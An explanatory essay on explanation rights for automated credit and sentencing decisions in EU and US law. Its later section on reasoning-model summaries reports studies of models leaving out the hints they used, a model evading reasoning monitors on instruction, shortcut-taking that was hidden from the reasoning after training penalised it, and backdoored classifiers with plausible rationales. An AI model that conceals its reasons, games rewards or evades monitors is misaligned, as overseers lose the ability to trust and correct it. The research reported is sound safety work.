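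The bureau appealed, arguing that the mere possibility that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time" should not be enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and set aside the lower court's judgment. The lower court had not established that the mail-order company had taken any particular decision about the man, so nobody could assess whether the score had strongly influenced a decision or how it had affected him.

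The German presumption would not have helped him on these findings, because it requires a refusal soon after the bureau supplies the score. It would help people who know that a company turned them down but can't show why. The Austrian judgment does not mention a similar presumption, so an Austrian applicant may still have to persuade a court to investigate what the company did with her score.

### Whether a surrogate's account is enough

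None of these judgments expressly decides whether a provider may explain its decision model through a surrogate. The closest passage concerns CK's case, where the bureau had described one calculation but a different one had apparently led to the refusal. The Court of Justice held that, if so, the bureau had to explain the difference and the procedure behind the "actual" profiling, so an account of another calculation would not be enough.

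This rules out the clearest failures. The lender's model refused Applicant 10, the high earner from Northside, but the income surrogate would have approved her. An explanation based on that surrogate contradicts her result, as CK's did. A surrogate with 95% fidelity would contradict the result of one applicant in 20, and that applicant's claim would be no weaker because the explanation works for the other 19.

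The harder cases are those in which the surrogate and the decision model agree. Applicant 8 earns £24,000 and lives in Northside. The lender's secret rule is to approve people who earn at least £30,000 and live outside Northside, so it refuses her, and so do both one-test surrogates. Here is how four possible explanations compare with the words of the judgment:

| Explanation sent to applicant 8 | True of the lender's model? | Shows which data it used? |
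|---|---|---|
| "We approve people who earn at least £30,000." | No | Only income |
| "We approve people who live in Southside." | No | Only postcode |
| "We would have approved you if you had earned £30,000 and lived in Southside." | Yes | Both |
| "We approve people who earn at least £30,000 and live in Southside." | Yes | Both |

The first two explanations come from surrogate models with 90% fidelity, but neither describes the procedure that the lender "actually applied". The third is a counterfactual that the lender can check by running its model. The fourth is the model itself, which the lender may want to keep secret.

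There is still a good case for accepting approximations. The Court of Justice wants a concise explanation rather than the full algorithm, so every explanation of a complicated model will leave something out. The Court also refuses to excuse providers whose models are complex, so a bank that uses a neural network must give its applicants a simplified account, and a surrogate model is a common way to produce one. The judgment does not prohibit complex models, but no such bank could comply if courts demanded an account that was short, readable and exact. The Court itself suggests describing how changes in the data would have altered the result, which also leaves out most of the model.

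But an explanation can leave things out without describing a different model. A counterfactual omits most of the decision model and is still true of it, whereas the income surrogate is a false description of how the lender treats people. The more convincing reading of "actually applied" is that a provider may simplify as much as it likes, as long as everything it tells the applicant is true of the model that decided her case and it doesn't hide which of her data were used.

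On this reading, a provider may still use a surrogate to draft an explanation, but it would have to test each statement on the decision model before sending it. For applicant 8, the lender could rerun the model with her income set to £30,000 and find that the result is still a refusal, which would show that the income explanation was incomplete.

Feature attributions fall somewhere in between. They can include the right inputs, but one of the earlier SHAP examples gave weight to income although the model used only postcode, and another gave none to postcode although the model penalised the applicant's district. Either could mislead the applicant about which data the lender had used.

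The BGH's requirement to explain weights makes surrogates even riskier. The imitations of Amazon's search rankings showed that equally accurate models can give the same input very different weights, so a surrogate's weights can't simply stand in for those of the model that made the decision. SCHUFA may not need a surrogate. German law required scoring to use a recognised statistical method. Blasek gives logistic regression as an example, and the owner of a regression model can read its weights directly. If SCHUFA's older scores worked this way, the obstacle to explaining them was secrecy rather than complexity. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score with twelve stated criteria.

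### What applies in December 2026

Two newer EU laws add rights to an explanation. Both can apply when a human has taken part in the decision, so they cover some refusals that Article 22 does not.

| Law | Who must explain | When | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a bureau whose score is decisive | The decision is solely automated and has significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
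| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the AI system | A decision based on certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, has significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

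The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives a borrower the right to an explanation if the assessment of her credit involved automated processing, even if a loan officer read the file and made the decision himself. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review its assessment and decision. The directive covers consumer loans, so it probably wouldn't have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract.

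People generally rely on the national laws that implement a directive. Member states were supposed to pass theirs by November 2025. Germany was late. The Bundestag's committee report on the German bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), is dated 15 April 2026.

A new provision on scoring, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, also took effect on 20 November 2026, as Hubrig notes. It came too late for the four claimants, whose cases concern letters from 2023. Courts will have to read it together with Article 15(1)(h). The provision can't bring back a general exception for trade secrets, because the Court of Justice rejected Austria's.

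The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is less certain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the proposal would delay, but it covers only systems which that chapter classifies as high-risk, so a lender could argue that delaying the chapter also delays the right. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Someone refused credit automatically has a more certain claim under the GDPR, and a borrower whose file a human also reviewed can use the consumer credit rules.

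## Stated reasons for credit refusals and secret scores in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must be ready to give its reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Applicants therefore avoid the European argument over whether a refusal was "solely automated". The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the detailed rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains under the Act. Neither covers risk scores in criminal courts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider such a score at sentencing even though the company behind it kept the method secret.

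### What a refusal notice must contain

The lender normally has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant. It can state its reasons in the notice. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the lender can instead tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must be specific, so it is not enough to say that she did not reach the lender's qualifying score.

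The CFPB's official interpretation of this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. Listing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit bureau score doesn't satisfy the duty, because the lender has to explain its own decision.

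If applicant 10, the high earner from Northside, lived in the United States, a letter that gave her income as the reason for refusal would break these rules, but one that gave only "place of residence" would probably comply. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The lender also does not have to disclose its formula or tell her what would have changed the result. It decides how many reasons to give, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

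### Reasons from a points scorecard

Many older credit models are scorecards, which give an applicant points for each item and add them up. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The items on which the applicant falls furthest below that average become the stated reasons.

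Suppose that a lender requires 200 points and an applicant scores 134:

| Item | Her points | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 45 | **25** | 50 | **30** |
| Debt relative to income | 25 | 40 | **15** | 45 | **20** |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | **10** | 40 | **25** |
| Recent credit applications | 22 | 30 | **8** | 34 | 12 |
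| Time at current address | 10 | 16 | 6 | 25 | **15** |
| Income | 42 | 47 | 5 | 48 | 6 |
| Total | 134 | 203 | 69 | 242 | 108 |

The four largest shortfalls in each comparison are in bold. The two lists have the same first three reasons in a different order, but the fourth is recent credit applications in one and time at current address in the other. The lender may send either list. Its discretion is fairly small, and anyone with the scorecard and the averages could check the result.

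### Reasons from a complex model

A complex model has no separate points for each input, so the lender needs a method such as SHAP to divide the score among the inputs. SHAP extends the older practice of comparing points. If the lender applied it to the scorecard, using all applicants as the reference data and treating each input as independent, the attributions would equal the shortfalls in the last column.

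For other models, the lender also has to choose how to fill in missing inputs and how to divide an effect that two inputs produce together. It then has to rely on an estimate made from a limited number of queries. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a balance of $200,000 than on one of $50,000. For that model, "late mortgage payments" is an incomplete reason, but if the lender also named the balance, some borrowers might pay down their mortgages and fall behind on other loans.

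The lender then translates the model's inputs into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "delinquent credit obligations". FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, says lenders group related inputs under one code partly to make notices readable and partly to protect proprietary information.

Grouping related inputs can change which reason comes first. Suppose income adds 9 points to an applicant's risk, while payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late add 4 points each. Income is the largest single input, but late payments come first as a group, with 12 points. Grouping probably gives the applicant a better account here, since the three inputs describe the same problem, but the lender also chooses how to group inputs, and she can't see that choice.

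### Testing the tools that lenders use

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested whether commercial explanation tools pick out the inputs that matter. They worked with seven vendors: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers built four models from US credit bureau records. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while a larger neural network and a tree-based model could use all 652.

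Five of the vendors named four drivers of refusal for each of 3,000 rejected credit card applicants. The researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, then ran two tests:

- The neighbour test finds another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model approves the neighbour, something else must have mattered to the refusal, so a low approval rate is good.
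- The change test alters the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and reruns the model. A high approval rate is good.

| How the four inputs were chosen | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised risk most (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
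| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

SHAP clearly identified relevant inputs on the complex models, while LIME did barely better than random choice. On the logistic regression, LIME did worse than SHAP in the neighbour test but better in the change test. A lender that validated its tool on a simple model could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

The remaining two tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring whether each input had raised or lowered the applicant's risk. On the complex models, about a fifth of their neighbours were approved. This ranking can list something in an applicant's favour, such as a high income, as a reason for refusing her. Because Regulation B lets the lender write "income" without saying whether it was too low, she might never notice the mistake.

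The tools also disagreed with one another. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Blattner and colleagues report that most disagreement among the good tools disappears after allowing for correlations and grouping related inputs, but the correlations are better evidence for this than the grouping. The inputs that different tools named were closely correlated, so their explanations often referred to the same part of an applicant's record. Sorting the inputs into 14 categories, such as "credit limit" and "severe delinquency", raised the better tools' agreement only to 2.3 out of 4. Agreement reached 3.1 with four very broad categories based on the type of loan, but with so few categories, tools will often agree by chance.

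These results are more favourable to SHAP than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, who tested whether it could predict the effect of small changes. The two findings are compatible, because predicting those effects is harder than finding four inputs that matter more than four picked at random from hundreds. Even with the best tool, changing the four inputs reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals, so the notice can list real factors and still be poor advice.

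The study could not establish which inputs had caused each refusal, so it shows only that some tools are better than others and better than chance. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the vendors, and nobody tested the translation into reason codes. Applicants see only the translated reasons, so the accuracy of real notices is largely unknown.

### The CFPB's position in late 2026

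The CFPB once warned lenders, in circular 2022-03, that they may break the law by using a model too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, according to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). In a footnote, the CFPB told them to validate any approximate model they used to produce reasons. In circular 2023-03, it warned them against simply picking the closest reason from its sample forms, which is much like what Earnest's employees allegedly did with their menu.

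The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In a notice quoted by PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. There is no sign that it has since reinstated either circular.

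The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation, which still require specific and accurate reasons and make no exception for complex models. A lender that can't identify its reasons can't comply, with or without the 2022 circular. Lenders have lost the explicit instruction to validate their explanation tools, which the FinRegLab results suggest was good advice. The CFPB may also be less willing to enforce the duty.

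A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B had covered disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that, under the new rule, the Act does not create liability for disparate impact, and that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree. The duty to give reasons is not among the main changes it lists.

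An applicant may therefore learn from an accurate notice that her address counted against her, but the CFPB no longer treats the resulting approval gap between racial groups as a violation by itself. The Federal Reserve, however, warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

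Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show applicants all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. A full list of data would reveal inputs that a four-reason notice leaves out, but it would not by itself show which inputs mattered.

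### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years.

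Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, treated the method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him personally, and that it took his sex into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the information behind them, which came from his own answers and public records of his offences. It accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had held his sex against him.

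The court also limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and what conditions to impose. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the decisive factor when judging whether supervision would be safe. They must give reasons other than the score that independently support the sentence.

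Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

- the company has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and it needs regular monitoring and updating
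- its developers did not design it for sentencing

The court's answer on secrecy is weak. Loomis could check whether the company had recorded his past offences correctly, but not whether it gave them sensible weights or added them up properly. The applicant with 134 points would be in the same position if she could confirm her late payments but not see the scorecard. The Wisconsin justices ruled without knowing the formula, whereas European courts can now examine secret scoring information themselves before deciding what to disclose. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's limited understanding of COMPAS a significant problem and objected to her colleagues' refusal to let Northpointe file a brief.

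The warnings have a similar weakness. They give a judge reason to doubt a score but no way to estimate how wrong it might be, or in which direction. A cautious judge might ignore the score, while another might read the warnings and still give it full weight.

The better defence of the ruling is that the score was supposed to make little difference. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, because nobody can verify a judge's later account of what he would have done. The score adds nothing if other reasons fully support the sentence, and if it does affect the sentence, the defendant has lost his liberty partly because of a calculation he couldn't examine.

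Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to consider the questions about secrecy, sex and race, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts.

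## Reasoning summaries shown by providers of language models

Loomis could read his risk scores but not the calculation behind them. People who use a large language model may see more, because many of these models, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer, and the provider may offer a summary of it. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes how the company's Claude models use this working to restate the question, try different approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. The model then draws on this text to write its answer.

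The provider usually keeps the full text of the reasoning. If a lender used one of these models to review loan files, the lender would see at most a summary, and a rejected applicant would see only what the lender chose to share.

### What the three companies show

Anthropic no longer gives developers a model's full reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and the model that did the reasoning doesn't receive the summary. With newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers get no readable reasoning unless they ask for the summary. Several of these models may also refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full, according to Anthropic's older guide *Extended thinking*.

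OpenAI also withholds the raw text of its models' reasoning. Developers can request a summary, though some must first verify their organisation, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. That guide covers GPT-5.5, but Vercel, which sells access to many companies' models, lists the same option in documentation that uses GPT-6 Astra as an example. Google offers developers optional "thought summaries" of its Gemini models' reasoning, but its *Gemini thinking* says a summary may be empty, for example when the model did little reasoning.

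| Company | Full reasoning | Summary | Who writes the summary | Reason given for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Encrypted only | On request for newer models | A different model | Preventing misuse |
| OpenAI | Encrypted only | On request | A "summarizer" | Safety |
| Google | Encrypted only | On request | Not stated | None stated |

All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including the part that customers can't read. In one of OpenAI's examples, hidden reasoning makes up 86% of a response, or 1,024 of its 1,186 tokens (the pieces of words that models process).

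OpenAI gives the safety reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. It gave a commercial reason as well in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024 and listed competitive advantage among the reasons for hiding the raw text. A competitor could train a model on such text, much as a lender's staff train a surrogate on the decision model's answers. Anthropic does not specify whether "misuse" includes copying.

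### Two places where a reason can disappear

Suppose a lender gives a reasoning model the file of applicant 10, the high earner from Northside, and the model refuses her because of her postcode. Her postcode could be missing from the summary for two different reasons:

| Written reasoning | Summary | Where the postcode disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| "Her income is fine, but many borrowers in Northside default." | "I weighed her income against other risks." | Between the reasoning and the summary |
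| "Her income is fine, but her debts worry me." | "Her debts are a concern." | Between the cause of the refusal and the reasoning |

In the first case, the reasoning is faithful but the summary is vague. In the second, the summary is accurate but the reasoning is unfaithful because it cites something other than what the model relied on. A lender that sees only the summary can't tell which has happened, or whether anything is missing.

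The two gaps also combine:

share of cases in which readers learn of an influence = share in which the reasoning mentions it × share of those mentions that the summary keeps

If postcodes influence 100 refusals, the reasoning mentions the postcode in 60 of them, and the summaries keep 75% of those mentions, readers learn about the postcode in 45 cases. Summaries that kept every mention would raise this only to 60.

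### How much the summaries leave out

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but gives no measurements to support this. Published comparisons of summaries with full reasoning appear scarce. Outsiders can't make such comparisons for hosted models whose providers withhold the full reasoning.

An example in *Reasoning models* shows why it would help to compare summaries with the original reasoning. A user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers in one short sentence. The summary is several times longer and describes, in the first person, a plan to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer contains no such hint. The model may have considered adding one and dropped the idea, or the summariser may have embellished a much plainer text. Readers who see only the summary cannot tell which happened.

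The companies could measure this gap without publishing any reasoning. They could take a random sample of full reasoning texts, list the considerations in each, and report how many the summaries keep and how many they add. They should report the considerations that changed the answer separately, because a summary could keep nine points out of ten and omit the decisive one.

Outside researchers can do something similar with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that companies hosting its open-weight models return the raw reasoning by default. Researchers could summarise that text with another model and count what the summaries omit. They would learn how much summaries tend to lose, but not what OpenAI's own summariser leaves out.

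### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers have studied the second gap much more. In a common experiment, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, measured how often models' reasoning mentioned hints they had used to answer questions. Some hints were open, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, while others were hidden in the question's formatting. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average. The figure for DeepSeek's R1 was 39%.

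Newer models may behave differently, and whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint also depends on the type of hint. A model can copy an answer suggested by a professor without any working, so it can easily leave the professor out of its reasoning. If the hint is a calculation that leads to the answer, the model may have to work through it in writing, where a reader can see it.

Dhoot tested simple hints and complex hints that required computation on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a replication of earlier work on Google's models. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at a rate well above the baseline, but for complex hints the rate was close to the baseline. Dhoot also found no correlation between how often models followed hints and how often they concealed having done so. Researchers need to measure both, because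 a model that rarely follows hints may still conceal it when it does.

Written reasoning is therefore fairly good evidence about a long calculation or a complicated plan, but less reliable for simpler decisions. Marking someone down for living in Northside takes no calculation, so it resembles a simple hint, the kind of influence that models can most easily leave out of their written reasoning. The same is true of marking someone down for a surname or a place of birth, the details that the admissions program at St George's picked up.

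Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three types of test for what written reasoning reveals in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Intervention tests, which include hint experiments, change something in the prompt and check whether the reasoning reveals the effect of the change. Process tests check whether a reader can tell from the reasoning how the model reached its answer. Outcome-property tests check whether a reader can use the reasoning to predict some feature of the answer, such as a deliberate flaw.

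OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade the systems that read its reasoning when testers instructed it to. The risk seemed mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits Dhoot's results. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than an earlier model to break security and safety restrictions. Because the model was following instructions when it evaded the systems, the tests are not evidence that it usually hides its reasons.

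### When training penalises the reasoning

Dhoot found that models often mention a hint even when they don't need to. This tendency probably comes from the later stages of training, and Dhoot warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against systems that monitor their reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

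In the same run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the problem was shrinking, even though it was growing.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. The size of the effect and how well it carries over to larger models are less certain, because this was a single small run that did not produce any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

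### Classifiers that give a reason with each label

Some organisations use language models to sort texts, for example to decide whether a post is abusive or which department should handle a complaint. The model can return a short rationale with each label. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (August 2026), Liu and Zou examined whether these rationales could help expose a classifier that someone had tampered with. Such a classifier works normally unless a text contains a hidden trigger, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose.

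Liu and Zou's main test checks how closely the wording of the rationale matches the text it is supposed to explain. The auditor needs a few hundred ordinary examples to learn what normal rationales look like, but doesn't need to know the trigger or see inside the model. The researchers tried the test on two fairly small language models, five data sets and four kinds of tampering. The test caught nearly all the attacks in most combinations and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of ordinary texts. It missed about half the attacks in the worst combination.

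These attackers had altered only the labels, so the rationales often failed to match them. Liu and Zou then tested classifiers that an attacker had also trained to give plausible rationales. The main test missed most of these attacks, even when the researchers allowed it to flag 10% of ordinary texts. They then added a more elaborate test, in which they asked the classifier to quote its evidence and checked whether it would give the same label to the quotation alone. With that test added, 46% to 63% of the attacks still succeeded.

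Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". They found strong evidence about whether a rationale matches the text and weaker evidence about whether the quoted passage supports the label. Whether that passage caused the decision remained an open problem. Their conclusion seems right for lending too. An odd explanation gives an auditor a reason to investigate, but a plausible one doesn't clear the provider. However, the study covers deliberate tampering with classifiers, so it doesn't show how often ordinary reasoning models give false reasons.

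### The case for withholding the full text

Providers have good reasons not to publish everything their models write. A model that refuses a dangerous request may work through harmful details first, so publishing its reasoning could reveal those details. Competitors could also use the reasoning to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. OpenAI's openness about gpt-oss is consistent with this second reason, because anyone can already download those models.

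One reason to show summaries instead of the raw reasoning is to preserve the reasoning's value as evidence. OpenAI argued in 2024 that it could monitor a model's thinking only if it left the text unaltered, so it did not want to train the model to make that text comply with its policies or please users. It also did not want to show users text that had not been trained in this way. If companies had to publish the reasoning, they would have a strong motive to make it presentable, and Google's training run suggests that doing so could easily make it less informative. A summary lets a company control what customers read without training the model to make its original reasoning presentable.

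This is a convincing argument for withholding the raw text from the public, but not from everyone outside the company. The monitoring benefits outsiders only if the company does it properly and acts on what it finds. An auditor bound by confidentiality could compare a sample of summaries with the full texts without helping competitors or exposing dangerous details to the public.

The companies already have a way to preserve the evidence. Anthropic sends developers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Developers can't read it but may have to send it back to continue a conversation, and Anthropic's servers can decrypt it. In principle, a lender could keep the copy with the applicant's file, and a court could later have Anthropic decrypt it so that the court could examine it in private, as European courts can with a secret scoring formula. Anthropic built the system to keep conversations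 going and does not describe it as a service for courts.

### How summaries differ from a lender's surrogate

A reasoning summary resembles the surrogate models that lenders use. A second model often produces it, and the provider controls its format and level of detail and uses it partly to keep the original reasoning secret. The reader can't check the summary against the original.

The main difference from a surrogate is that a language model's reasoning text may help produce its answer. Deleting or changing that text before the model answers might change the answer, whereas a lender could delete its surrogate without affecting any loan decision. The summariser therefore has better material to work from than a surrogate, which developers fit only to the decision model's inputs and outputs. But the summary does not affect the answer it accompanies, so it is still a post-hoc explanation.

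Summaries are in one respect harder to score than surrogates. Anyone with the lender's decisions can calculate a surrogate's fidelity, but a summary such as "her debts are a concern" doesn't predict the decision for another applicant, or for the same applicant with smaller debts. To test the summary, someone has to rerun the model with different debts.

Like a lender that buys scores from an outside vendor, a lender that bought access to a reasoning model would owe refused applicants in the United States accurate reasons for decisions whose full reasoning it could not read. Copying those reasons from the summary would be risky, because the summary may not match the reasoning and the reasoning may not reflect what drove the decision. The lender could instead change only the postcode and rerun the model, as an auditor with query access would. Since a language model may answer the same question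 differently each time, the lender should run each version several times and compare the refusal rates. If the model refused applicant 10 in 18 of 20 runs with her Northside address and in 2 of 20 with a Southside one, the lender would have strong evidence that her address mattered, even if no summary mentioned it.

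## Simple decision models as an alternative, and the secrecy objection

A lender that scored people with a short table of points could look in the table to learn whether applicant 10's address had counted against her, instead of doing 40 test runs. Rudin argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models this simple instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. Critics reply that simple models can be less accurate, and companies fear that explaining a simple model truthfully would reveal it to their competitors.

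### How a simple model decides

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 60 points on this scorecard:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | under £30,000: 10; £30,000 to £44,999: 20; £45,000 or more: 30 |
| Debts as a share of income | over 50%: 0; 25% to 50%: 15; under 25%: 30 |
| Late payments in the past two years | two or more: 0; one: 15; none: 40 |

An applicant earns £34,000, owes 40% of her income and has paid late once. She gets 20 + 15 + 15 = 50 points, so the lender refuses her. She can work out from the table that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 (60 points), debts below 25% of her income (65 points) or no late payment (75 points). She doesn't need the lender to choose a counterfactual for her.

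Written as a rule list, the secret model in the example of the ten applicants would look like this:

1. If the applicant lives in Northside, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if she earns less than £30,000, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Applicant 10 stops at the first line, and that line is the reason for her refusal.

An additive model is a more flexible scorecard:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments)

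Each f is the curve for one input. If the curves change only in steps, they can be written as a table again. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes stepped additive models with few steps as the most common kind in financial risk scoring. Some lenders convert the total into a probability, as logistic regression does, and a higher total always gives a higher probability.

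In all of these models, the explanation is the decision rule itself, so the two can't differ. The lender has no reference data to choose, no neighbourhood width to set and no surrogate whose errors it could shift from one group to another. If an applicant adds up her points and gets a different total from the lender's, either there is a mistake or the lender used a second, undisclosed model.

This protection depends on the lender disclosing the whole model. If the lender swapped the first two lines of the rule list, it would make the same decisions. But the line about income would then apply to applicant 8, who earns £24,000 and lives in Northside, instead of the line about her district. A lender that sent her only the line that applied could therefore choose which reason she saw by choosing the order of the lines. If it sent her the full list, she could find out the same things whatever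 the order.

### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Rudin's case depends on the accuracy of simple models as well as the faults of post-hoc explanations. Rudin argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, such as income or the number of previous offences.

One of her examples is a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check the result in seconds, and anyone who thinks courts should ignore sex or age can see that the model uses both.

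Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Many different models often predict the same data about equally well, as the imitations of Amazon's rankings did, and a large enough collection of good models will probably include a simple one. She accepts that finding it can take more computing and expertise than training a black box. She mainly proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were, which would at least make a lender test its claim that it needs a complex model.

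Zhong and colleagues compared short rule sets with two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. They held back a fifth of each data set for testing:

| Credit data | Test cases | Rule set | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | about 2,090 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| German Credit | 200 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| Kaggle loan approvals | 96 | 84.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

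The two smaller data sets provide little evidence. On the Kaggle data, the rule set made only four more correct predictions than the random forest, 81 against 77. On German Credit, guessing the more common outcome every time would be right for 70% of people, so none of the models had learned much. The FICO result is the most informative, and there the rule set was 1.7 points less accurate than the boosted trees, or about 36 more mistakes. Selbæk and Hammer's comparison in September 2026 also put an additive model slightly behind the average black box. The evidence therefore suggests that simple models lose little accuracy on tabular data, and sometimes none.

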